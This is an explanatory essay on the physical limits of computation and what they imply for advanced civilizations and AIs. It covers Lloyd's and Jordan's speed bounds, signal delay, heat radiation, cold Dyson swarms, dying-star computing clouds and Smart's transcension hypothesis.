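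In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the atoms and doesn't make its logic faster. To use that energy, the ultimate laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation, releasing as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb and somehow keeping it inside a litre. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion, or a small piece of the Big Bang. In principle the computer's exact state would be known, so its entropy would be zero, but anyone who didn't know it would see only plasma at about a billion degrees.

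The laptop would also have to get rid of faulty bits by radiating them from its surface. Lloyd calculated how fast it could do this and found that it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would need an energy throughput of 4 × 10^26 watts, as much as the Dyson swarm in the opening example collects from a star.

A computer made of ordinary matter is a more plausible goal. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and electric and magnetic forces between particles allowed 10^15 operations per bit per second, the machine would perform about 10^40 operations per second. Reilly and Lloyd put the combined speed of all the world's electronic computers at about 10^21 operations per second in 2025, so this kilogram would be 10^19 times faster. However, reading and rewriting just 10^23 bits over an external connection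 that carried 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

### Jordan's objection

Lloyd's speed limit assumes that each operation takes the computer to an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a computer does not have to meet this assumption. The design builds on Richard Feynman's idea of using a line of qubits as a clock. A pulse moves along the line and triggers one gate at each position.

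A quantum pulse can be spread over many positions at once. Jordan makes it about as wide as the whole G-gate program and pads both ends of the program with long runs of gates that do nothing. The pulse begins entirely in the first run and ends mostly in the last. On the way, the computer passes through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is, so the Margolus–Levitin bound sets a minimum time for about three changes of state instead of G. When each gate acts is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked so that the gates still act in the right order. In one worked example, the program has finished with a probability of at least 88% when someone reads the result.

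If the forces between qubits have a fixed strength, the basic version of Jordan's design runs longer programs more slowly. For a program of G gates, the number of gates performed per unit of time falls in proportion to 1/G, and the energy falls in proportion to 1/G². The ratio of speed to energy therefore grows without limit, even though the computer slows down. A second version keeps a constant speed as its energy spread shrinks, but its average energy is well above the minimum. Jordan left open whether speed could grow without limit at fixed energy and fixed force, and whether such a computer could tolerate errors.

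Jordan concluded that a general speed limit needs other assumptions, such as a maximum density of qubits and a maximum speed for signals. If there are at most ρ qubits per cubic metre and signals travel at speed v, a gate acting on two neighbours takes at least about ρ^(-1/3)/v. For silicon with one qubit per atom and signals travelling at the speed of light, this minimum is about 9 × 10^-19 seconds. A kilogram of silicon could then perform around 10^43 gates per second, tens of millions of times fewer than the ultimate laptop but a thousand times more than Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter. Using the Bekenstein bound to set ρ would give a more fundamental limit, but Jordan doubts this is valid, since it may not be clear which parts count as neighbours where quantum effects on gravity are strong.

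Later work has largely accepted the objection and clarified which computers Lloyd's limit covers. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, explain that it holds for classical logic when every gate takes the machine from one distinguishable state to another, even if many gates work at once. They know of no useful limit for gates that change a quantum state only slightly. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021) adds that some theoretical models of black holes exceed the limit when physicists apply it to how fast a quantum state's complexity can grow.

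This gap also matters in research on specific kinds of computer. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) applies the Margolus–Levitin bound to conventional search but finds that the bound sets no strict limit on adiabatic quantum search, which gradually transforms a starting state into the solution. Such a search reaches an orthogonal state only once, no matter how large the problem.

There is also evidence that real computation can come close to the predicted relationship between energy and speed. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) examines how many gates a machine that passes through a sequence of orthogonal states can apply one after another in a fixed time. With ordinary control systems, the rate grows at most as the square root of the power, so quadrupling the power at most doubles the speed. With control systems that exploit quantum effects, the rate can grow almost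 in proportion to the power. Woods proved that both kinds of machine can exist in theory and run any program, but expects useful quantum versions to be hard to build.

### What the limits mean for compression

These limits leave a civilization a great deal of room to compute more without expanding. Even if Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter were a billion times too high, a kilogram could still do ten billion times as much computing as all the world's computers did in 2025. Heat would probably restrict such a machine long before quantum mechanics did. At 10^40 operations per second and one error per trillion operations, correcting the errors at 300 K would release at least 1.2 gigawatts of heat from that kilogram. The share of this capacity that a civilization could use therefore depends mainly on its error rate and cooling.

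The case for density is weaker. The formula 2E/πħ doesn't include volume, so a kilogram scattered across a planetary system has the same maximum number of operations per second as a kilogram in a box. This contradicts the assumption behind the argument for compression, that a unit of resource provides more computing in a denser machine. Compression even reduces memory, which in Lloyd's estimate is proportional to the fourth root of the volume. Squeezing the ultimate laptop into a thousandth of a litre would leave it with about 18% of its memory. Dense machines have an advantage only when their parts need to exchange signals quickly.

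The limits also give no one a reason to want less energy. Under Lloyd's formula, doubling the energy doubles the number of operations, and building a second identical machine doubles the memory as well. Woods's result implies that a civilization with ordinary control systems would use power better by building more machines than by building faster ones, provided the work can be divided among them. Each extra machine also needs matter, which supplies nearly all the energy in Lloyd's calculation. Even a civilization that had reached these limits at home could gain as many operations from each new kilogram as from the first.

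## Signal delay and how large one mind can be

The parts of a dense computer can exchange signals sooner than those of a spread-out one, though a dense computer performs no more operations per joule. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If every step of a computation needs a result from the far side of the machine, each step takes at least as long as light takes to cross the machine.

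Chip designers already face this problem. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) points out that during one cycle of a 5-gigahertz processor, light could reach a point only about 3 centimetres away and return. Electrical signals in silicon are three to thirty times slower. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) states that one clock cycle is far too short for a signal to cross a chip.

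The table gives delays for larger machines, assuming signals travel at the speed of light and each part takes a billion steps per second. An astronomical unit (au) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Distance | One-way signal time | Local steps in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Across a 2-centimetre chip | 0.07 nanoseconds | 0.07 |
| Across a planet the size of the Earth | 0.042 seconds | 42 million |
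| 1 au | 499 seconds | 5 × 10^11 |
| Centre to edge of a structure 538 au in radius | 3.1 days | 2.7 × 10^14 |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 3.2 × 10^21 |

A civilization might build a sphere 538 au in radius to keep its computers cold, since a sphere that size could radiate a Sun-like star's whole output at about 17 K. But signal delay makes even a planet large for a fast mind. If a mind took one step per nanosecond and each step felt as long as a second, a light-speed message sent straight through the Earth would seem to take 16 months.

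### Serial and parallel work

Work is serial when each step needs the result of the one before, and parallel when many steps can happen at once. To measure how parallel a machine's work has to be, Lloyd divided the time a signal takes to cross the machine by the average time a bit takes to flip. In the ultimate laptop, a signal takes about 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross and a bit flips in about 4 × 10^-20 seconds, so a bit can flip about 10^10 times before a signal from it reaches the far side. The laptop can therefore use its full speed only on problems that split into pieces that rarely need to exchange results.

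Compression changes this ratio little. Making the laptop's radius ten times smaller cuts the crossing time tenfold, but the radiation inside gets hotter and its bits flip 5.6 times faster, so the ratio falls by a factor of 1.8. The smaller machine would still run a serial problem ten times faster if each step required a signal to cross it. The ratio falls below 1 only if the kilogram collapses into a black hole, where a signal could travel around the hole in about a fifth of the time a bit takes to flip.

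The speedup from adding processors is also limited. Markov describes a 1988 result by David Fisher. In t steps, only parts within a distance proportional to t can send signals to the place where the answer appears. Those parts fill a volume proportional to t³, and each can take at most t steps, so together they contribute at most about t⁴ steps. A computation that needs 10^20 steps on one processor therefore needs at least about 10^5 steps on any number of processors in three-dimensional space.

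Similar reasoning gives a best size for a machine that works in rounds, with every part exchanging results at the end of each round. The number of processors grows with the cube of the machine's radius, so a wider machine finishes the work in each round sooner. But the exchange takes longer, in proportion to the radius. If the work divides evenly and heat is no obstacle, the total time is shortest when the radius is proportional to the fourth root of the work in each round. For example, if each round has 10,000 times as much work, the fastest machine is ten times as wide.

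### Sandberg's Jupiter brains

In *The physics of information processing superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) examined how physical limits would shape "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021) summarizes the four constraints he considered: how densely processors and memory can be packed, how fast they run, how long signals take to travel between them, and how the machine gets energy and sheds heat. Faster processors make signal delays longer relative to the time each computing step takes, so Sandberg favoured concentrated modules that do most of their work independently.

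One of Sandberg's designs, Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere 18,000 kilometres across, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Fusion reactors power it, and radiators on a surrounding shield release its heat. In a layout he called a cortex, the processors and memory form an outer layer only 1.35 kilometres deep. Optical connections fill nearly all the rest, even though only 1% of the links are long-range. This layout makes the processors easier to cool, but puts many of them far apart and leaves little room for memory. Light takes 0.06 seconds to cross Zeus, during which a processor running at a billion steps per second would complete 60 million steps.

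Zeus would also need material from far beyond the space it occupies. Sandberg suggested getting its carbon from the cores of gas giants or from stars. In his account, a civilization becomes more efficient while it continues to grow. As it expands its computing towards the physical limits, resources become scarcer, and beings that exist as software have an advantage because they need less. Competition for scarce resources would also give efficient beings a reason to gather more.

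### Heat leaves through the surface

A machine makes heat throughout its volume but can release it only through its surface. If a machine with a fixed power output shrinks to half its radius, it has a quarter of the surface, so its absolute temperature has to rise by 41% to radiate the same heat.

Sandberg later calculated how heat limits a computer's size in the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* A sphere of radius R that produces P watts of heat per cubic metre generates 4πR³P/3 watts. At surface temperature T it radiates 4πR²σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Setting these equal gives the largest possible radius, R = 3σT⁴/P.

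Sandberg used a temperature of 3,600 K, above which he expected molecular matter to melt. The last column shows the result of the same formula at roughly room temperature.

| Type of computing | Heat (watts per cubic metre) | Largest radius at 3,600 K | Largest radius at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present processors | 10^8 | 29 cm | 0.014 mm |
| Human brain | 1.4 × 10^4 | 2 km | 10 cm |
| Quantum-dot logic | 6.2 × 10^4 | 470 m | 2.2 cm |
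| Quantum-dot logic at 3% speed | 62 | 470 km | 22 m |

The last two rows show why very large computers would probably be slow. Running reversible logic at 3% of full speed cuts the heat from each cubic metre about a thousandfold, so the sphere can be a thousand times as wide. The larger sphere contains a billion times as much matter, so even at the lower speed it does about 30 million times as much computing.

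These figures assume that heat reaches the surface easily. Pumping a coolant through the machine and out to larger radiators would allow a bigger machine, but the pipes take up space. Sandberg estimates that processors would fill well under 1% of a sphere one kilometre in radius if it ran quantum-dot logic at full speed, and 86% if it ran at 3% of that speed.

*Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) derives general rules for how computing speed grows with size. If each operation releases a fixed amount of heat, as in an irreversible computer, total speed can grow only with surface area, or R² for a computer of radius R. A reversible computer can do better by running each processor more slowly as it grows. Each step releases heat in proportion to its speed, so N processors running at speed r release heat at a rate proportional to Nr². If the surface area A limits this rate, r is proportional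 to √(A/N), and total speed, Nr, is proportional to √(AN). Since A grows as R² and N grows as R³, total speed grows as R^2.5.

Doubling the radius therefore gives four times the computing for an irreversible machine and 5.7 times for a reversible one, but takes eight times the material. Eight separate machines of the original size would give eight times the computing, provided they were far enough apart to cool independently. Wrinkling the surface of a single large machine doesn't solve the problem, because all the heat still has to pass through the smallest convex surface that encloses it. Spreading machines out makes them easier to cool but increases the signal delay between them.

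Heat also makes it harder for processors to work together. The second part of Earley's *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) studies reversible processors with so little free energy that they step backward almost as often as forward. Suppose a fraction b of a processor's moves counts as net progress. Two processors must reach the meeting point at the same moment to exchange information. Each is there only about a fraction b of the time, so meetings happen at a rate proportional to b². If b is one in a thousand, a processor makes one step of progress per thousand moves, but a pair completes only about one exchange per million. In a larger machine b is smaller, so communication slows more than independent work. Earley found that the machine could avoid most of this penalty by letting only a few processors communicate at once and giving them a larger share of the free energy.

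### One mind or many

The physicist Frank Wilczek has argued that signal delay would keep advanced technology small. In an article quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), he observed that light travels just over an inch between the steps of a 10-gigahertz computer, and concluded that thinkers who wanted to be both quick and coherent would stay compact.

Wilczek's argument applies only to the size of a single mind whose parts need up-to-date information from one another at every step. A civilization could still build vast numbers of inch-wide minds and gather fuel and material for them from many stars.

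Even a single mind may not need to be so small. Neurons in the human brain fire at most about 100 times a second, but signals can take up to 100 milliseconds to arrive, so the brain tolerates delays of several firing intervals. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) proposes that a unified conscious system can be no wider than the distance light travels in the time the system takes to combine information. Biological systems typically take 100 to 500 milliseconds, so the paper's estimate of the maximum width is 10^7 to 10^8 metres, about one to eight times the width of the Earth. A mind that combined information more slowly could be larger.

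Larger systems could think at several speeds. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) discusses artificial minds powered by matter falling into giant black holes. If such a mind were one parsec (3.26 light-years) in radius, signals could take 3.3 years to travel from its centre to its edge. The workshop's participants expected fast local processes to do most of the computation and slower ones to combine the results, with the whole system synchronizing only when necessary. Such a system might be one coherent mind or a loose federation whose members sometimes compete. The workshop's report suggests that a coherent mind might have no maximum size, provided its design could adapt to longer delays.

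Signal delay limits how fast a mind can think, but not how much it can think in total. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* considers a civilization the size of a supercluster, a vast group of galaxies, in which a message takes 326 million years to cross. If matter lasts 10^34 years, the civilization could still update its entire state about 10^25 times. Its slowness might matter little in a distant future when hardly anything happens outside it.

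Long signal delays would be a serious disadvantage against a quicker rival. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) points out that an agent that has to respond within a given time can use only the computing power close enough to contribute. This also applies to groups of communicating agents. Competition is therefore a reason to make urgent decisions in small, fast machines, but not a reason to own only those machines.

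### Two goals compared

How much signal delay matters to expansion depends on what an AI wants to compute. Suppose first that it wants to run one long calculation of a trillion rounds, in which every part needs the latest results from every other part. A chip that completed a billion rounds per second would finish in 17 minutes. Signal delay alone would make the calculation take about 1,350 years on a machine as wide as the Earth, and about 16 million years on a machine 1 au wide. Processors around other stars would be useless for this calculation unless each round contained an enormous amount of work. The AI could still import fuel and spare parts from those stars, or run other calculations there.

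Now suppose an AI wants to test as many designs for a material as it can, and each test is independent. A machine 1,000 light-years away could receive its instructions, work alone and send back only the best designs. Over a million years, sending the signals there and back would take up 0.2% of the time, so for this goal a second star's worth of computers would be nearly as useful as the first. *Universal Limits on Computation* describes a similar arrangement in which machines gather matter, compute with it on the spot and send only their results home.

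Some goals don't even require colonies to send back results. If an AI values happy lives wherever they occur, computers that run such lives are just as valuable to it after contact ends. Olson (2022) calculated in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* that if a civilization spreads between galaxies at more than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the volume it finally occupies will never be able to signal its home galaxy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that coordination would fail even between stars. The home civilization could not control colonies beyond contact, but they could still use the resources around them.

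*That is not dead which can eternal lie* concludes that a civilization that valued only knowledge shared among all its members would gain little by expanding far beyond its own supercluster, because the expansion of the universe will eventually cut off contact with everything outside. The supercluster would still give it thousands of galaxies.

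## Why cold computers need large radiators

Spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool, and a cooler machine can erase more bits with each joule. For this reason, Ćirković and Bradbury predicted that civilizations devoted to computing would move to the cold outer parts of the Milky Way. They expected heat to keep limiting the efficiency of computing however far technology advanced.

### Moving to the edge of the galaxy

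The computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested in 1971 that advanced computers would release their heat into the CMB. Ćirković and Bradbury thought younger civilizations could not do this, because starlight keeps solid objects too warm. Gas between the stars adds little heat, since a dust grain in our part of the galaxy absorbs about a million times as much energy from ultraviolet starlight as from collisions with gas atoms. Giant clouds of gas and dust block much of this light, but they form and break up within about a million years and often produce dangerous massive stars.

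Another advantage of the outer galaxy is that exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts are rarer there. Ćirković and Bradbury also count the gas's lower heavy-element content as an advantage, even though heavy elements are useful for building things. Stars make these elements by fusing hydrogen, and most of the energy escapes. A civilization that found unused hydrogen could run the fusion itself and keep both the energy and the elements. Matter thins out rapidly towards the edge of the disk, and the shortage eventually stops the migration. Ćirković and Bradbury expected the benefits of the journey to outweigh the energy it used, since a compact civilization could travel slowly on little energy and would compute more efficiently when it arrived.

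Moving to the galactic rim could increase the number of erasures per joule by at most about half. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett 2026) estimates that a dark object in the galactic disk, far from any one star, already settles at about 3.5 to 4 K, and the CMB is at 2.725 K. Moving from 300 K to 4 K increases erasures per joule 75-fold, and a civilization can achieve most of that gain without leaving its own planetary system. The temperature argument is therefore a better reason to move away from a star than to cross the galaxy.

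These are also the temperatures of objects that generate no heat of their own. A working computer has to release its own heat as well, so it needs enough surface area to stay near the temperature of its surroundings.

### How area grows as temperature falls

The heat a surface radiates grows as the fourth power of its temperature, so a machine that halves its temperature needs 16 times the area to radiate the same power. For a flat panel that radiates from both sides, Garrett's formula gives about 0.001 square metres per watt at 300 K and 425 square metres per watt at 12 K. A data centre drawing one gigawatt would therefore need about one square kilometre of panel at 300 K and an area the size of California at 12 K.

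Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated how much computing a machine powered by starlight could do at a given temperature. Wright modelled the machine as a complete shell that radiates outward, which is simpler to analyse than a swarm. Any real structure would be a swarm, because a solid shell would not stay centred on its star (Wright, 2020).

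1. The shell takes in the star's whole power L and must radiate the same amount. At temperature T, this requires an area of L/(σT⁴), where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant.
2. Thermal radiation at temperature T carries entropy of 4/(3T) per joule. Starlight therefore brings in entropy at a rate of (4/3)L/T\*, where T\* is the temperature of the star's surface, and the shell's own radiation removes it at a rate of (4/3)L/T.
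3. The difference is the most entropy that the computers can add.
4. Each erased bit adds k ln 2, so the maximum number of erasures per second is (4/3)(L/kT ln 2)(1 − T/T\*).

The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest fraction of the incoming energy that an ideal engine could turn into work. Wright explains that the Landauer limit still holds for each small amount of heat, but that some of the heat can leave at an effective temperature below T. This is why the factor of 4/3 seems to let erasure use less energy than the limit allows. Garrett omits the factor of 4/3, which makes the estimates in *Slysh haloes* slightly conservative.

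Applying these formulas to a star like the Sun gives the following results.

| | Shell at 300 K | Shell at 12 K | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum erasures per second | 1.7 × 10^47 | 4.4 × 10^48 | 26 times as many |
| Radiating area (square metres) | 8.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^29 | 390,000 times as much |
| Radius of the shell | 1.7 au | 1,080 au | 625 times as wide |
| Erasures per second per square metre | 2.0 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 15,000 times fewer |

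Most of the gain comes from the 25-fold drop in temperature, and the rest from the better Carnot efficiency. Cooling further is even less worthwhile, because near 2.725 K a radiator absorbs almost as much heat from the CMB as it emits. Cooling the shell from 12 K to 3 K would take about 800 times the area but only quadruple the number of erasures.

*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) describes a hypothetical machine near this limit, a "blackbox" the size of a galaxy made of around 10^50 tiny computers at about 3 K. Each could erase up to six billion bits per second, making it about as powerful as an ordinary present-day computer, and together they could erase about 10^60 bits per second.

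### When material is scarce

Wright concludes from the same formulas that a civilization would usually do better to run its computers hot. Once a shell surrounds its star, the number of erasures per second grows roughly as the square root of the shell's radius. If the thickness stays the same, mass grows as the square of the radius. The computing rate therefore grows only as the fourth root of mass, so doubling it takes about 16 times the mass.

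Running hot has an even greater advantage if there isn't enough material to surround the star. If a single panel is moved ten times farther out, it collects a hundredth of the power. Its temperature falls by a factor of about 3.2, so it makes about 3.2 times as many erasures with each joule, but overall it makes about 32 times fewer erasures per second. By Wright's formulas, the best position for a lone computing panel is only about 1.8 times the star's radius, where it would be hotter than 4,000 K, so in practice it should orbit as close to the star as it can without melting.

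As the owner adds panels, they begin to block each other's light, and eventually it becomes worth moving them farther from the star. For panels on random orbits, Wright found that the best distance from the star is about 70% of the radius of a complete shell with the same total area. At that distance, the panels have about twice the area needed to surround the star, but they overlap at random, so roughly 13% of the starlight still escapes.

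Wright also examined the "Matrioshka brain", Bradbury's proposal for nested shells in which each outer shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. If the inner shell is at temperature T₁ and the outer one at T₂, the inner shell can add entropy in proportion to 1/T₁ − 1/T\*, and the outer one in proportion to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The sum is 1/T₂ − 1/T\*, which is what the outer shell could have added alone. At the Landauer limit, nested shells therefore do no more computing than the outer shell could do alone, and with less than ideal engines they do less.

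Nested shells could help a civilization whose computers were far from the limit. Such computers use a fixed amount of energy per operation at any temperature, so they can do more operations if the same energy is used several times. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could together do work at about 3.6 times the rate at which the star supplies energy.

The workshop report by Curtis and colleagues follows Wright in treating very cold Dyson spheres as unlikely, and puts the bottom of the usual temperature range at about 100 K.

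### When energy is scarce

Garrett accepts Wright's formulas but disputes the assumption that mass is the scarce resource. Cold machines do less computing per second with each kilogram than hot ones, but more with each joule. A civilization that planned to last for billions of years might care more about its energy supply than about the mass needed for construction, which it would have to gather only once.

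Garrett calls the machine such a civilization would build a "Slysh halo", after V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that large structures in space would tend towards low temperatures for the sake of efficiency. It is a sparse swarm of thin panels in the outskirts of a planetary system, where objects settle at temperatures between 5 and 28 K. How far out these temperatures occur depends on the star's brightness. The swarm lets most of the starlight pass, so the star would look normal.

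| Star | Brightness (Sun = 1) | Distance for 28 K | Distance for 12 K | Distance for 5 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-like (type G2) | 1 | 99 au | 538 au | 3,100 au |
| Orange dwarf (K5) | 0.15 | 38 au | 208 au | 1,200 au |
| Red dwarf (M3) | 0.010 | 10 au | 54 au | 310 au |
| Faint red dwarf (M5) | 0.0015 | 4 au | 21 au | 120 au |

An isolated object at 538 au is colder than the complete shell in the earlier example would be at that distance, because the object can radiate in every direction. The distances given here assume round objects, and a flat panel facing the star would be about 19% hotter at the same distance.

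Starlight can power a computer even at 550 au from the Sun, where a square metre receives only about 5 milliwatts. The power it receives falls with the square of distance, and so does the heat it can radiate at the local temperature. A panel large enough to release a computer's heat is therefore always large enough to collect its power, so the same panel can do both.

Cold surroundings would also reduce the need for refrigeration. Some superconductors would work without cooling at distances of more than about 9 au from a Sun-like star. Niobium, which engineers use in many superconducting circuits, would need to be more than about 900 au away.

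Garrett assumes the panels are made of film weighing 5 grams per square metre, which is within the range of weights for today's solar sails. At 12 K, the mass of the halo then depends only on how much power it releases.

| Power released (watts) | What the power represents | Mass of film (kilograms) | Comparable mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 | Humanity's present use | 4 × 10^13 | 0.2 of Halley's Comet |
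| 7 × 10^19 | A halo that could be detected 33 light-years away | 1.5 × 10^20 | 0.2 of the dwarf planet Ceres |
| 3.8 × 10^22 | A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output | 8 × 10^22 | 1.3 Kuiper belts |
| 5.7 × 10^23 | All the output of a faint red dwarf | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.2 of the Earth |
| 3.8 × 10^26 | All the Sun's output | 8 × 10^26 | 0.4 of Jupiter |

Garrett argues that a civilization could build the smaller haloes from debris like that in the Kuiper belt, the band of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Such debris is already far from the star, and its gravity is so weak that lifting material off it takes hardly any energy.

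The amount of material needed depends heavily on the thickness of the panels. Wright notes that a shell one centimetre thick at 1 au would need about as much material as the Earth contains. A 12 K shell of that thickness around the Sun would have more than three times the Sun's mass. Starlight limits how thin the film can be, because it pushes the film outward. Around a Sun-like star, this push would offset about 15% of the star's gravitational pull on Garrett's film. Film lighter than about 1.5 grams per square metre would drift out of the system if released from a body on a circular orbit.

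### Which resource would run out first

Garrett writes that nobody can settle in advance whether mass or energy would be scarce, but the figures in the mass table suggest that in many cases it would be mass. The haloes that need little material to build use very little of their star's light. For example, the halo that weighs a fifth as much as Ceres leaves more than 99.9999% of the starlight unused. The same film at 1 au would collect about a tenth of the Sun's output and run at about 330 K. Each erasure would take more energy there, but the film could perform roughly 20,000 times as many per second.

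Using all the Sun's output at 12 K would make energy scarce, but the film would weigh about 13,000 times as much as the Kuiper belt and nearly 70 times as much as the four rocky planets combined. The giant planets have enough mass, but they are mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for panels. A civilization around a Sun-like star might have to bring in solid material from elsewhere or make it by fusion.

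Cold computing makes more sense around a faint red dwarf, where a fifth of an Earth mass would be enough to use all the light. Garrett adds that such a star may give off a substantial fraction of the Sun's lifetime energy, but over about a trillion years instead of ten billion. It also makes sense for a machine that runs on a limited store of fuel, because the machine can save fuel for later, while starlight it doesn't use is lost unless someone else collects it.

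This trade-off weakens the case for staying home. A civilization using all the light of a Sun-like star would need 390,000 times as much film to get the 26-fold gain from cooling its computers. It could get the same gain with 26 times as much film by building 300 K swarms around 25 more such stars. The film for all 26 swarms would weigh slightly less than the Kuiper belt. Travel between the stars would use resources, and signals between the swarms would take years, but a civilization short of material would have good reason to expand before cooling its computers.

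### Using a dying star's wind

A star near the end of its life can supply some of the material. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a working paper in which Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and their colleagues studied this possibility. As a star like the Sun ages, it swells, becomes thousands of times brighter and sheds a wind full of carbon and silicate dust. The dust would be the raw material for tiny computers that communicate by radio, and the wind would carry them outward to where they were needed.

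The resulting cloud would have a radius of about 220 au and contain roughly as much material as the Earth. It would run at 150 to 200 K, much warmer than Garrett's haloes. Laughlin and Adams estimate its maximum speed at 3 × 10^50 bit operations per second, about 70 times the maximum for the 12 K shell around a Sun-like star. Communication and other limits would keep it below that speed.

The cloud's owners would have to rebuild it about every 300 years because the wind keeps blowing, and this stage of the star's life lasts only around 10,000 years. Even if it ran at maximum speed throughout that stage, the cloud would do no more computing than the 12 K shell could do in about 700,000 years, a tiny part of a Sun-like star's lifetime. The cloud suits a civilization that wants a lot of computing quickly and doesn't mind wasting energy.

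### Small, cold machines far from stars

All these designs assume that computers erase bits. Reversible computers erase far fewer, so they could instead be compact, shielded bodies drifting between the stars, perhaps as small as an asteroid or as large as a planet. Supporters expect these machines to combine reversible logic with superconductors and quantum computing, all of which tend to work better in the cold.

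Frank Wilczek reached a similar conclusion without relying on the heat saved by reversible logic. Centauri Dreams reports that he wrote, in the same 2018 column as the argument about signal delay, that advanced quantum computing works best where it is cold and dark. Rough Type's *AI* quotes his conclusion that advanced civilizations would "expand inward". The two arguments fit together because the basic steps of a quantum computer are reversible.

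How much such a body could compute depends on how much heat it makes. A sphere the size of the Earth at 12 K can radiate about 600 gigawatts, enough for 5 × 10^33 erasures per second. An ordinary computer that erased one bit per step could therefore take at most 5 × 10^33 steps per second. A reversible computer with one error per trillion steps and negligible friction could take about 10^44 steps per second, which is 10^23 times the combined speed of all the world's computers in 2025.

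Hydrogen fusion could supply the machine's 600 gigawatts for a billion years using about 3 × 10^13 kilograms of hydrogen, less than a fifth of the mass of Halley's Comet. A civilization that wanted only one such machine would therefore not need a star.

To keep the body cold, the builders would still have to leave out radioactive elements and let the material cool. The Earth leaks about 47 terawatts of heat from its interior, which would keep its surface at around 36 K even without the Sun. The builders would also need a thick shield against cosmic rays, which can damage delicate hardware and cause errors, but the shield would absorb the rays' energy. Given Ćirković and Bradbury's figures for cosmic rays and starlight near the Sun, a body that absorbed both would settle at about 4.7 K even if it did no computing.

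The limited surface area for radiating heat would also leave most of the machine idle. An Earth-mass computer made of parts with a million silicon atoms each could take about 10^53 steps per second if every part took a billion. At 12 K, it could shed only enough heat to run at a billionth of that speed. To run it at full speed, its owners would have to reduce the heat from errors and friction another billionfold, let the machine run hotter, or break it up and spread out the pieces.

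### Dense, cold or powerful

An irreversible computer cannot be dense, cold and powerful at the same time, because a sphere's size and surface temperature set the most heat it can radiate. If a sphere the size of the Earth released the Sun's whole output, its surface would be at about 60,000 K, far too hot for any solid machine. Radiating the same power at 12 K would take a shell more than a thousand au in radius, while an Earth-sized sphere at 12 K could radiate only 600 gigawatts. Reversible computing performs more steps per watt, but the remaining heat must still leave through the surface. A civilization that ran cold computers on a star's whole output would therefore need an enormous radiator, even if it never expanded to other stars.

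## Black holes and the hypothesis that civilizations turn inward

No object of a given size can hold more information than a black hole, and any black hole with more than about 60% of the Moon's mass is colder than the cosmic microwave background. Black holes therefore interest both authors who expect advanced computers to be dense and authors who expect them to be cold. In his transcension hypothesis, John Smart proposes that a black hole, or something like one, is the destination of every advanced civilization.

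The idea that civilizations disappear by turning into something unrecognizable is as old as the Fermi paradox. According to *Fermi's Paradox*, the Russian rocket scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky posed the paradox and answered it this way, and Smart's hypothesis is a variation on his answer.

### Smart's argument

The argument of *The transcension hypothesis* has four steps.

1. *Computing becomes denser and more efficient.* Intelligent systems learn to do more with less space, time, energy and matter. Smart calls this STEM compression, after the initials of those four quantities.
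2. *The trend is universal.* Identical twins differ in many details but go through the same stages of growth. Smart thinks that civilizations also vary in most respects but share a few stages of development.
3. *It ends in a black-hole-like state.* Black holes appear to Smart to be ideal for computing, learning, harvesting energy and travelling forward in time. They might also let civilizations merge and create new universes.
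4. *Civilizations therefore leave the visible universe.* Young ones may broadcast briefly or alter small parts of a galaxy, but mature ones turn inward. Those that resist are developmental failures, and very rare.

In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) adds that greater density brings greater "interiority", which includes feelings, consciousness and the capacity to simulate. On this view, a civilization would gain a richer inner life by withdrawing.

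The history of computer chips fits the first step, but chips are still far less dense than black holes. Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, cites an estimate by Lloyd that computers would reach the black-hole limit by 2205 if Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, continued. Lloyd also wrote that the law depends on human ingenuity and that no known technology could compress matter that much.

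The comparison with twins is weaker. Twins develop alike because they inherit the same genes, which natural selection shaped over many generations. Civilizations on different planets have no common inheritance of this kind. Smart suggests that black holes produce new universes. If they do, and if universes that led to intelligence left more descendants, civilizations might share such an inheritance, but nobody has evidence that universes reproduce.

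### Smart's tests

Smart proposed that astronomers could test the hypothesis without a full theory of it. A civilization's stray radio, radar and television signals should always stop once it develops postbiological intelligence, and visible signs of its planets and their atmospheres should disappear later. Smart also predicted a "galactic transcension zone", an inner ring of the galaxy from which the older civilizations have already disappeared. Planets with signs of life should be much rarer there than in the rest of the galaxy's habitable zone.

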